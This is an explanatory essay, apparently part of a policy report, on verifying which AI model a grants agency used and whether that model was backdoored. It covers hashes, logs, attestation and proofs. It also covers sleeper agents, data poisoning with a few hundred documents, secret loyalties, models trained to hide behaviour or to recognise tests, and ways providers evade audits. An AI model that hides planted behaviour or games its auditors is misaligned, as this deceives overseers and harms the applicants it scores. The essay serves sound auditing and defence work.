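*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the providers do not sell it. Customers have little besides the model's name to tell them which model they are using. The researchers found 17 of these services, which scientists had used in 187 papers. They tested 24 models from three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check based on the models' answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through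 Google and about 37% through the resellers.

Such checks can be wrong. Most of these sellers are anonymous, so a vendor with a government contract has much more to lose than they do. Even so, their customers included researchers with papers at leading AI conferences, who presumably knew more about models than most grants offices do.

### Hashes and signatures

An institution that holds the weights itself can do much better than a name, because it can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. For the word "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3. Suppose the grants agency ran a downloadable model on its own computers:

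1. The developer publishes the hash of the weights file.
2. The agency downloads the file, computes the hash itself and compares all 64 characters.
3. It tests the model and writes the hash into its approval.
4. Whenever the server starts, a program hashes the file it is about to load and saves the result with the date.
5. When an applicant complains, the agency compares the hash saved for that day with the one in the approval.

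If the hash of the weights file matches the hash of the approved one, the weights are almost certainly identical. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, and nobody has publicly produced two files with the same hash. Hashing a very large model takes minutes. The agency would have to separately hash the configuration, which includes the model's instructions, because the hash of the weights doesn't cover it. When somebody edited Grok's instructions, the hash of its weights would have stayed the same.

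The comparison is reliable only if the computer running it has not been compromised. An attacker who controlled the server could replace the program in step 4 with one that always reports the approved hash. If the agency instead asked its vendor for a hash, the vendor could send the published hash while running a different model.

An attacker who broke into the developer's website could replace both the file and the hash beside it. Developers can guard against this by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. People must trust the developer to protect the key, because a thief or a dishonest employee could use it to sign a corrupted model. The signature would also be valid if the developer unknowingly signed a model with a backdoor.

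### A public log

The agency's saved hashes would not convince an applicant who suspected that it had rewritten them after the complaint. A transparency log addresses this by giving outsiders a fingerprint of the whole record:

1. The log's software hashes every entry. An entry might hold an application number, a version identifier and the hash of the model's output.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number.
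3. It repeats this until one hash is left, the "root". A million entries take 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.
4. The operator publishes the root, or sends it every day to an auditor.

To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator gives the applicant the entry and the 20 partner hashes it was combined with, one from each round. The applicant hashes the entry, joins the result to the first partner, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining partner. If the final result matches the published root, the entry was in the log when the operator published that root. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and a log of the agency's 12,000 applications would need only 14. Changing one character of an old entry would change every hash computed from it, including the root. Other applicants' entries stay private if each includes a random number, which prevents anyone from guessing an entry's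 contents and checking the guess against its hash.

A dishonest operator could show one root to the auditor and another to applicants, so the auditor and applicants need to compare the roots they receive. The log also doesn't protect against an entry that was false from the start, so if the vendor supplied the wrong version identifier, the log would preserve the mistake.

### Comparing answers

Someone without the weights can still examine the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn this into a standard statistical problem, asking whether two sets of texts come from the same source. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, the "reference", and can proceed like this:

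1. Choose 25 prompts, such as the opening words of Wikipedia articles.
2. Collect about ten answers to each from the reference and ten from the service, using the same settings.
3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word).
4. Average this count over pairs from the reference, over pairs from the service, and over mixed pairs.
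5. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.

If both sources run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 10 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 10, and a reference answer and a service answer match at only 7. The result is 10 + 10 − (2 × 7) = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random piles, recalculates, and repeats this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

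This test had a median detection rate of 77% in trials with known alterations, including watermarks and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights. A bug or a badly implemented setting could have the same effect, so this does not establish that any of the companies was dishonest.

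A provider that wanted to escape detection probably could. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised version, but the programs did no better than chance. The two-sample test caught quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when one answer in five came from the substitute and the rest from the real model, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the rate of false alarms. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the real model.

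Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* It relies on models' tendency to give some answers more often than others when asked to pick a letter, number or colour. The audit asks five such questions 50 times each, and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. They tried it on 16 recent models, secretly substituting each one for each of the others. For the four models they studied most closely, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. In simulations it could also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute, with a typical error of six percentage points when half of them did.

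But the test also reacts to changes in configuration, not just changes of model. DeepSeek's unchanged model failed at least 99% of the time when told either to answer directly or to answer in lower case. A grant-scoring product always adds its own instructions to the model, so it could fail when compared with the provider's plain model even if the vendor were honest. The agency would need a trusted copy of the whole product as its reference.

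Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, use similar comparisons to find which earlier models a model was derived from. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, their method found both 96% of the time. The method could expose a vendor selling a modified public model as its own, but it cannot identify which version ran on a given day. They tested it only on small models, with up to 3 billion weights.

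### Weights or configuration?

When a test finds a difference, the agency would want to know whether the weights or the configuration changed, because the provider usually controls the weights and the vendor writes its own instructions. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof that outside observation alone cannot settle this.

Suppose a model calls a certain kind of application "strong" 60% of the time and "weak" 40%, and somebody wants it to answer "weak" 70% of the time. They could retrain the weights to get that result, or they could leave the weights alone and add a step just before sampling that multiplies the probability of "strong" by 0.5 and the probability of "weak" by 1.75. Since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, both systems would give the same answers in the same proportions, however many times an auditor asked.

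The same method works for any set of words. If the model gives word *w* the probability *P*(*w*) and the desired probability is *Q*(*w*), the added step multiplies *P*(*w*) by *Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*). This works only if the original model gives every desired word a nonzero probability.

The two kinds of change are still not equally easy to make. To imitate a different model on every prompt, the added step would need that model's probabilities each time, which might require running it. But either change could easily produce a slight bias against one kind of applicant. Camargo accepts that response times or access to the system's internals might reveal which change was made.

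### Why the same prompt may not give the same answer

An auditor with the right snapshot might hope to confirm which model produced a decision by running the old application through it again. Random sampling can change the answer, but the auditor can remove it by making the software always choose the most likely token. Cai and colleagues did this with two open models and 100 prompts, and the answers from commercial services still never exactly matched those from their own computers.

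The cause is probably rounding. Computers store most fractions inexactly, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. A typical program gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A model makes billions of such additions, and their order can depend on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the server is handling. This usually doesn't change the output, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change too.

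Operators can fix the order of the calculations so that a rerun matches exactly, though this slows the model down. An auditor can instead accept small differences. TOPLOC, a method described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), does this by saving fingerprints of the numbers inside the model as it runs. Someone with the weights can later run the model on the same text and check that the new numbers match the fingerprints closely enough.

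These methods suit an auditor who has the weights, the full prompt and, for some methods, the random seed (the number from which the software generates its random choices). Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the customer of a closed commercial model never has these. The grants agency could use such a check only if the provider gave an auditor access or the model were open.

### Attestation and a design for grant scoring

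Attestation lets an outsider rely on a chip instead of the company that owns the computer. Some processors can run software in an area of memory that the computer's owner cannot read or change. When the software starts, the chip hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key from its manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature and compare the measurement with the approved one.

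Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a system of this kind for funding agencies:

1. The agency's software hashes the applicant's file exactly as it arrived.
2. It strips out everything a human reader would not see, such as invisible text and document properties, and reports anything that looks like an instruction to the model. It then hashes the cleaned text and logs both hashes.
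3. The scoring software starts in the sealed area. The chip measures the software, the weights, the scoring rubric and the prompt template. It signs the measurement together with the time and a fresh number from the checker, which stops anyone from reusing an old report.
4. A verifier outside the agency compares the measurement with a manifest, the list of approved hashes that the agency signed and published when it adopted its policy.
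5. Inside the sealed area, the software checks the cleaned text against the logged hash, adds the instructions and rubric, and runs the model. It hashes the complete input and the output.
6. It puts the hashes, the measurement, a timestamp and the output into a bundle, and signs the bundle with a key that exists only inside the sealed area.
7. The agency adds the bundle to a transparency log. A panel of people reads the output alongside the original application, makes the decision and records it separately.

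Someone who appeals a year later could give the bundle to an auditor, who could confirm that the approved model and rubric were loaded, that the applicant's own file was the input, and that nobody had changed the score since. Bicakci lists six threats, and the design handles some better than others.

| Threat | Protection |
|---|---|
| Applicants learn the model's habits and write to suit them | Partial: the agency keeps the model and rubric secret |
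| An applicant hides instructions in the file | Partial: cleaning removes the known tricks |
| Someone changes a score afterwards | Strong: the signature no longer matches |
| Someone loads the wrong model or rubric | Strong, if the manifest is right |
| Someone alters the application before the model reads it | Good: an auditor can repeat the cleaning on the original file |
| The cloud company reads the weights or rubric | Good, unless it can break the chip's protection |

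The fourth row depends on who keeps the manifest. If the agency keeps it, the agency can approve whatever it likes, so Bicakci would prefer that an independent body keep it.

Another gap is not on the threat list. An official could score the same application five times, keep the bundle with the preferred score and discard the rest. All five bundles would be genuine. The agency could prevent this by numbering every run and logging it before anyone sees the output.

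Bicakci did not build the system or measure its effect on performance, but Cai and colleagues measured the effect of the sealed area by running a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the sealed area reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token of each answer by 16%. With a single request, it reduced output by about 15%. The results may differ for larger models that run across many chips.

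Cooperation may be harder to get than computing power. The provider of a closed model would have to run it in a sealed area and commit to a hash of the model's weights, and the vendor would have to run its own software there too. If only the provider did this, the attestation would not cover the vendor's instructions.

Everyone would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software built into the chip. Researchers have broken some of this hardware, so a valid attestation is strong but not conclusive evidence. According to a company blog post, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's stated protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion matters because the company under suspicion may have the chips in its own building.

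### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can link an output to a model without requiring trust in the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and binds the provider to one set of weights without disclosing them. After the model answers, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or running the model. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing else about the weights.

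Checking can be much faster than repeating the calculation because two different polynomials of degree *d* are equal at no more than *d* points. For example, *x*² and 3*x* − 2 are equal only when *x* is 1 or 2. A proof system turns the steps of the calculation into polynomials, picks a random point, and checks whether what the provider claims matches what the rules require at that point. If the provider had cheated and the two polynomials were the ones above, a check at a random whole number between 1 and a million would have a two in a million chance of missing the difference, and real systems choose from far more numbers.

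Researchers long considered such proofs far too slow for language models. In 2024 Gao and colleagues cited a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. Bicakci still considered them impractical in April 2026 for models with tens of billions of weights. By November, two systems had produced proofs for models of that size: FlashProve, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and Solberg's Sable. Most of the figures below come from Solberg's comparison of the two.

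| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Llama 4 Maverick: 401 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B: about 32 billion weights |
| Time on one chip | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 398 seconds for 16,384 |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
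| What a proof normally checks | The next token | The whole reply, including random choices |

Llama 4 Maverick is apparently the largest model anyone has proved in this way. Proving an answer with FlashProve still takes far more computing than producing it. Song puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary service takes to read the same text, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar range. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Proving is much slower without specialised chips and software. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens on ordinary processors took 104 to 526 seconds with versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

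Even a proof of one token could be useful to the grants agency, because a score might be one token. But 1,024 tokens is only about 750 words, which is too short for most applications. Sable can handle longer applications, and Solberg estimates that proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. For 12,000 applications of that length, the proofs would cost about $770, take one chip 13 days and fill 1.7 terabytes. If each application had 16,384 tokens, the proofs would take 55 days, though several chips could share the work. An agency that could afford the scoring service could probably afford the proofs.

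Having to change the model is a bigger obstacle than the price. Both systems avoid rounding differences by calculating only with whole numbers, which slightly changes the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token as most likely as the ordinary version does 86% of the time. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the ordinary ones on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The agency would therefore have to test and approve the whole-number version, and the vendor would have to use that version to produce the real scores.

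Sable is also unsuitable for closed models, because each proof leaks a little information about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, and a single round of grants would produce more than half that many.

Some researchers save computing time by proving only a sample of the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the numbers inside the model, then reveals those along one path through it. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, and checking takes about 12 milliseconds. zkLLM, an older system that proves all of the work, took 388 seconds for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

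Song's FlashProve-Next also proves a random sample. It allows for rounding at each step, so the provider can keep its ordinary calculations. Its commitment covers the hidden instructions and the sampling rule as well as the weights, so it could detect a change of configuration that a proof about weights alone would miss. But Song has produced complete proofs only for models much smaller than Sable's, and at the default settings a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. The system is good enough to catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, but it is a poor defence against someone who wants to change a few scores, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from what it protects against.

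### What the grants agency could still show

The agency used none of these methods, and it is too late for most of them. It could hash its list of scores today and give the hash to an auditor, which would expose later edits but prove nothing about the previous eight months. A chip cannot attest now to a computation it ran last spring. A provider that still had the weights could in principle compute a cryptographic proof afterwards, but it would need the exact input, including the vendor's instructions, and the exact output, and the agency kept neither. Even with both, the output from the ordinary version of a model might not match the output from the whole-number version.

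The vendor and the provider may still have logs. Suppose the vendor's log lists a model snapshot for every application, and the provider's billing records show the same number of requests to that snapshot on the same days. The records would then support each other. Although both companies would prefer the same answer, they would have to make two sets of old records match to deceive the agency.

The old scores can provide a further check if the snapshot is still available and the vendor has kept its instructions. The agency could have a large sample of old applications scored twice more. If nothing has changed, the old score and the two new ones come from the same source, so each is equally likely to be the odd one out. Among 900 applications where one score stands apart from the other two, the old score should be the odd one about 300 times, and would seldom be so more than 330 times by chance.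 If the count were 400, the weights, the configuration or the serving software must have changed. Testing each month's applications separately might show roughly when.

A count near 300 would mean that the scores as a whole fit the snapshot in the vendor's log. It would not rule out that a similar model produced them or that a few were altered. The agency could therefore tell the rejected applicant which version the vendor recorded and whether the round's scores are consistent with it, but could not prove that this version scored the applicant's own proposal.

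## Can testing show that the approved model was clean?

A matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the weights since the institution approved them. If someone tampered with the model during training, the approved hash is the tampered model's hash, and later checks will still match.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend hashes mainly against "swap" attacks, in which someone replaces a good model with a bad one. Hashes are much less useful during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no finished version to compare them with. A developer could store every intermediate version along with the data that produced it, but for a large model this would probably take too much storage. Training also produces slightly different results each time, so an auditor who repeated it could not expect identical weights.

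To find out whether the approved model was clean, someone has to examine the model itself or the data that went into it.

### Three kinds of subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. Ordinary performance tests usually reveal sabotage. Subversion comes in three kinds, which this section illustrates with examples about grant scoring.

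| Kind | Example | Would ordinary testing find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | Lower scores for any proposal that criticises a certain government | Usually, because it appears whenever the subject comes up |
| Backdoor | Top marks for any application that contains a secret phrase | Rarely, because the tester would have to use the phrase |
| Sophisticated secret loyalty | Whatever helps one company, by methods the model picks case by case | Probably not, because the model may also hide what it is doing |

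A tester can look for bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the government they criticise. People may still disagree about what a neutral score would be, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that removing a bias is harder than finding it.

Testers have almost no chance of guessing a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger were a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰ possibilities. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three million years.

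Banerjee and Aarne think the models they considered lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, but expect that later models may have both. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have already become more likely to tell tests apart from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

### How little poisoned data it takes

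Poisoning a model means planting harmful material in its training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

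One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the shorter training that comes later. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned ones worked.

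Filtering the training data offers limited protection. A filter that caught 999 out of every 1,000 poisoned documents would raise the number of documents an attacker needs from 250 to 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that for a model with five trillion weights, 250,000 documents would be only about 0.0003% of the training text. Their calculation assumes that the 250-document result holds for models hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown.

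The experiment also omits much of what a real attacker would need. Its backdoor made the model write gibberish, which is easy to notice, and getting a model to raise one applicant's score discreetly might take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that companies normally do before release. In a separate test, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

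### Searching for something planted

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that further training may not remove a backdoor. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived safety training. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and then train the model not to repeat it, but this could hide a backdoor instead of removing it, according to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026).

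Researchers later found that a simple statistical test on a model's internal signals could detect these particular backdoors. It is unclear whether the test would work on a model trained to evade it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and others tried to discover it. Teams that could study the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Lamerton and Roger add that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that tools that break its internal signals into recognisable concepts could recover the objective.

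Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

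Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many different openings for the suspect model to continue, and did not need the weights. Tools that looked inside the model did worse. On average they helped a little with some of the versions trained on descriptions of their behaviour. They made almost no difference with versions trained on example conversations.

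This result may differ from the auditing game's because none of AuditBench's tools searched the training data. The investigator also sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence, so a more capable one might learn more from the weights. All 56 versions had something hidden in them, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the investigator would flag a clean model.

Lamerton and Roger built something closer to what the grants agency might fear. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 to favour one politician. When a user had extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act in about 70% of test conversations. With a different politician, it did so in at most 1%.

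The researchers then tried five ways to get the models to reveal the loyalty. None worked, even when the questions drew on knowledge of the kind of conversation that triggered the behaviour. When the questions drew on the politician's name instead, the best success rate was 17%. The trials were small, with 30 attempts for each method and model, so a method that really worked 5% of the time would fail all 30 about one time in five. Still, the researchers knew much more about the loyalty than an ordinary tester would.

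Searching the training data was more productive. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from the data and had another model rate how concerning each one was. When one in eight conversations in the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that got the highest rating were poisoned. When only one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three that got the highest rating was. Finding even one poisoned conversation should be enough to start an investigation.

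Checking a random sample of the training data works only if many of the documents are poisoned. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up about one part in 600,000 of the training text. If all the documents were about the same length, a random sample of 100 would have roughly a one in 6,000 chance of including a poisoned one, so an auditor would have to search all the training data.

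Even a complete search can miss some attacks. Banerjee and Aarne describe one called Phantom Transfer, in which a model checking the data could not pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the training data, because the model being trained infers both from examples that look harmless.

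Unlike an ordinary backdoor, a secret loyalty must benefit somebody. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, argues that this gives defenders a place to start. An auditor can list the likely beneficiaries and compare how the model treats each of them in the same situation. But testing 50 beneficiaries in 200 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. The grants agency could manage with far fewer by putting different companies' names on the same application, although this would miss a loyalty that appeared only under some unusual condition.

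### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better tools might catch more of these planted behaviours. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether any test could be good enough. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company is dishonest and plans to secretly charge the bank's customers for telling them how to change a few details of an application, perhaps the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. Working out the right change requires a secret key.

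They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Suppose a test *D* answers 1 when it thinks a model is tampered with. If *h* is the honest model and *h′* the tampered one, the backdoor is undetectable when the difference

|P(*D*(*h′*) = 1) − P(*D*(*h*) = 1)|

shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², or one over any other fixed power of *n*, as the size *n* of the problem grows. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, which computer scientists call polynomial time. Trying every possible application might expose the backdoor, but it would take far too long to count as efficient.

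The theorem has two versions, one for a tester who can see only the model's answers and one for a tester who can also see inside the model. In the first, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The backdoor responds only to applications that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. The proof relies on the same assumption as most of modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

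In the second version, the tester has the weights and the training data but still cannot tell whether the model is clean. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of network, in which a single layer of randomly chosen features feeds the final decision. The company uses the agreed data and training method, and cheats only in generating the random numbers. To detect this, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For one kind of network, the problem is about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it is related to finding a group of points that someone has secretly connected to each other among many randomly connected points (the planted clique problem).

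### Whether the assumptions survived autumn 2026

Several beliefs about which problems are hard were overturned in the autumn of 2026. One was the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs that the hypothesis is false, and a simpler refutation followed, according to Cook (2026), *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

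The theorem on backdoors does not depend on this hypothesis. It requires that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution. A method can be faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial-time method. If *n* is 10,000, *n*³ is a trillion, 2 to the power √*n* is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ has more than 3,000 digits. Refuting the hypothesis would rule out growth like 2ⁿ for 3-SAT, but not growth like 2 to the power √*n*.

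Anthropic's November work on lattices was more directly relevant. It included a quantum algorithm for attacking certain "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make encryption more efficient. The most practical earlier attacks had essentially ignored those patterns, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

The theorem relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, which need not have any such pattern. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on either kind. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, thought some of the other findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

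The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has also led to new attacks on lattice problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), written mostly by ChatGPT, derives an attack on structured problems and discusses extending it to others. The attack depends on unproven conditions, and Smart does not claim that it is practical. Like the new method for 3-SAT, it would take less than exponential time but more than polynomial time.

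| Version of the theorem | Assumption | After autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, when the tester sees only answers | One-way functions exist | Not refuted by the 3-SAT or lattice results |
| First simple network, when the tester sees everything | Problems about arbitrary lattices are hard | No polynomial-time attack in these results |
| Second simple network, when the tester sees everything | The planted clique problem is hard | Not settled by the 3-SAT or lattice results |

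### Why the theorem does not show that real models are compromised

The theorem shows what a dishonest company could do, but it is not evidence that any company has done it. It also concerns classifiers, while the grants agency uses a language model. One version of the backdoor is meant to stay hidden even from someone with full access to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. Real networks usually start from random numbers and then go through long training that adjusts every layer, and it is an open question whether this kind of backdoor would survive that. The version that works on any classifier can survive further training, but it was not designed to be hidden from someone who can read the weights.

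The attacker in the theorem also controls the training. Someone who can only plant text on public websites has much less power, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what one common type of poisoning can achieve. In this type, the attacker's secret rule for which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels on the poisoned examples. The argument is short:

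1. The attacker trains the model on examples, some labelled as triggers, until it can recognise new triggers.
2. The training method has therefore learned the secret rule from those examples.
3. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same method and learn the rule too.
4. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's own training would also have failed.

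Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not reconstruct. The result is most useful after an incident, because the defender needs the weights and many examples that trigger the backdoor. It does not help an auditor who has no such examples and is trying to find out whether a backdoor exists.

Developers have other advantages over outside attackers. They choose the data, keep intermediate versions of the model, and can search both later. An outsider who plants text cannot be sure it will get past the filters or have the intended effect. Cruder tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, makes the model suddenly worse, and Banerjee and Aarne say this would be obvious in the developer's training records.

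There are also few public cases. In one, planted text weakened the guardrails of DeepSeek's R1. In July 2025, people found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI called this unintended. It is mildly reassuring that outsiders noticed.

The shortage of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful backdoor would not become public. The developer's advantages also disappear if the attacker works for the developer. An employee can study the filters before writing the poisoned data, and a senior executive may be able to override the security rules. The grants agency can reasonably think a backdoor unlikely, especially compared with ordinary scoring errors, but only on the grounds that few people have both the motive and the access. The tests available to it could easily miss a backdoor.

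### What an auditor may say after a clean test

Random testing can give an auditor fairly strong evidence about ordinary errors, but not about backdoors. If the model makes no serious mistake on 3,000 randomly chosen applications, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes on similar applications is below 0.1%.

How strongly a clean result counts against planted behaviour depends on how reliably the method has found such behaviour in other models. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100 has planted behaviour. If a method finds 58% of planted behaviours, as AuditBench's best tool did, and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has planted behaviour from 1% to about 0.4%. If the method finds none, as with the questions in Lamerton and Roger's experiment that did not name the politician, the chance stays at 1%. The auditor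 should therefore publish the method's detection rate with the result and say which kinds of planted behaviour that rate covers.

More access allows the auditor to say more.

| What the auditor examines | What a clean result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The tests found no systematic bias or common error of the kinds they covered | Most backdoors and narrow loyalties |
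| Answers and weights | Methods with a stated success rate found no known type of backdoor in the file with this hash | New types, and models trained to evade these methods |
| Answers, weights and all the training data | A full search also found no recognisable poison | Poison that looks harmless, and false or incomplete records |
| All of these, plus the training run and its random numbers | The developer also trained the model as it said it did | Harmful data that nobody recognised |

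Nobody can yet provide what the last row of the table describes for a large model. Banerjee and Aarne hope that developers will learn to make training exactly repeatable, so that auditors can check it. Such a check would have to include the random numbers used in training, because the theorem shows that a dishonest trainer could follow every other instruction and still plant a backdoor.

None of the rows justifies saying "this model is clean". An auditor who had seen only the answers of the grants agency's model could write something like: "In 3,000 applications we found no serious errors, and changing the applicant's name or nationality did not affect the score. We could not examine the weights or training data, and our tests would probably not have found a backdoor." A vendor may not want to publish the last sentence, but a rejected applicant who suspects tampering needs that information.

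An agency that cannot rule out a backdoor can still make one less useful. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding small random changes to the input and averaging the results, to disable triggers that depend on exact details. For this to work, the agency must estimate fairly accurately how large a change the backdoor uses, and an attacker who knows about the defence can plan for it.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest using models from several developers to check each other's work. The grants agency could score every application with two unrelated models and have people read the applications on which the models disagree. If an employee at one developer had planted a backdoor and someone used it to win a grant, this check would probably expose it. The check would be less reliable against text planted on the public web, because both developers may have trained on the same page.

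## Who must show that a vendor cannot alter the model?

When neither records nor tests can rule out tampering, the result of a dispute may depend on who has to prove what. Two American courts faced this problem in 2026, after the Department of War (as the Defense Department now calls itself) declared that using Anthropic's Claude models was a risk to national security. In the grants case, an applicant suspects a model that the agency defends, but here the government suspected the model and Anthropic wanted to see the evidence. The courts reached opposite results about a month apart, under different statutes.

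### A disagreement over two uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not been written with AI's capabilities in mind.

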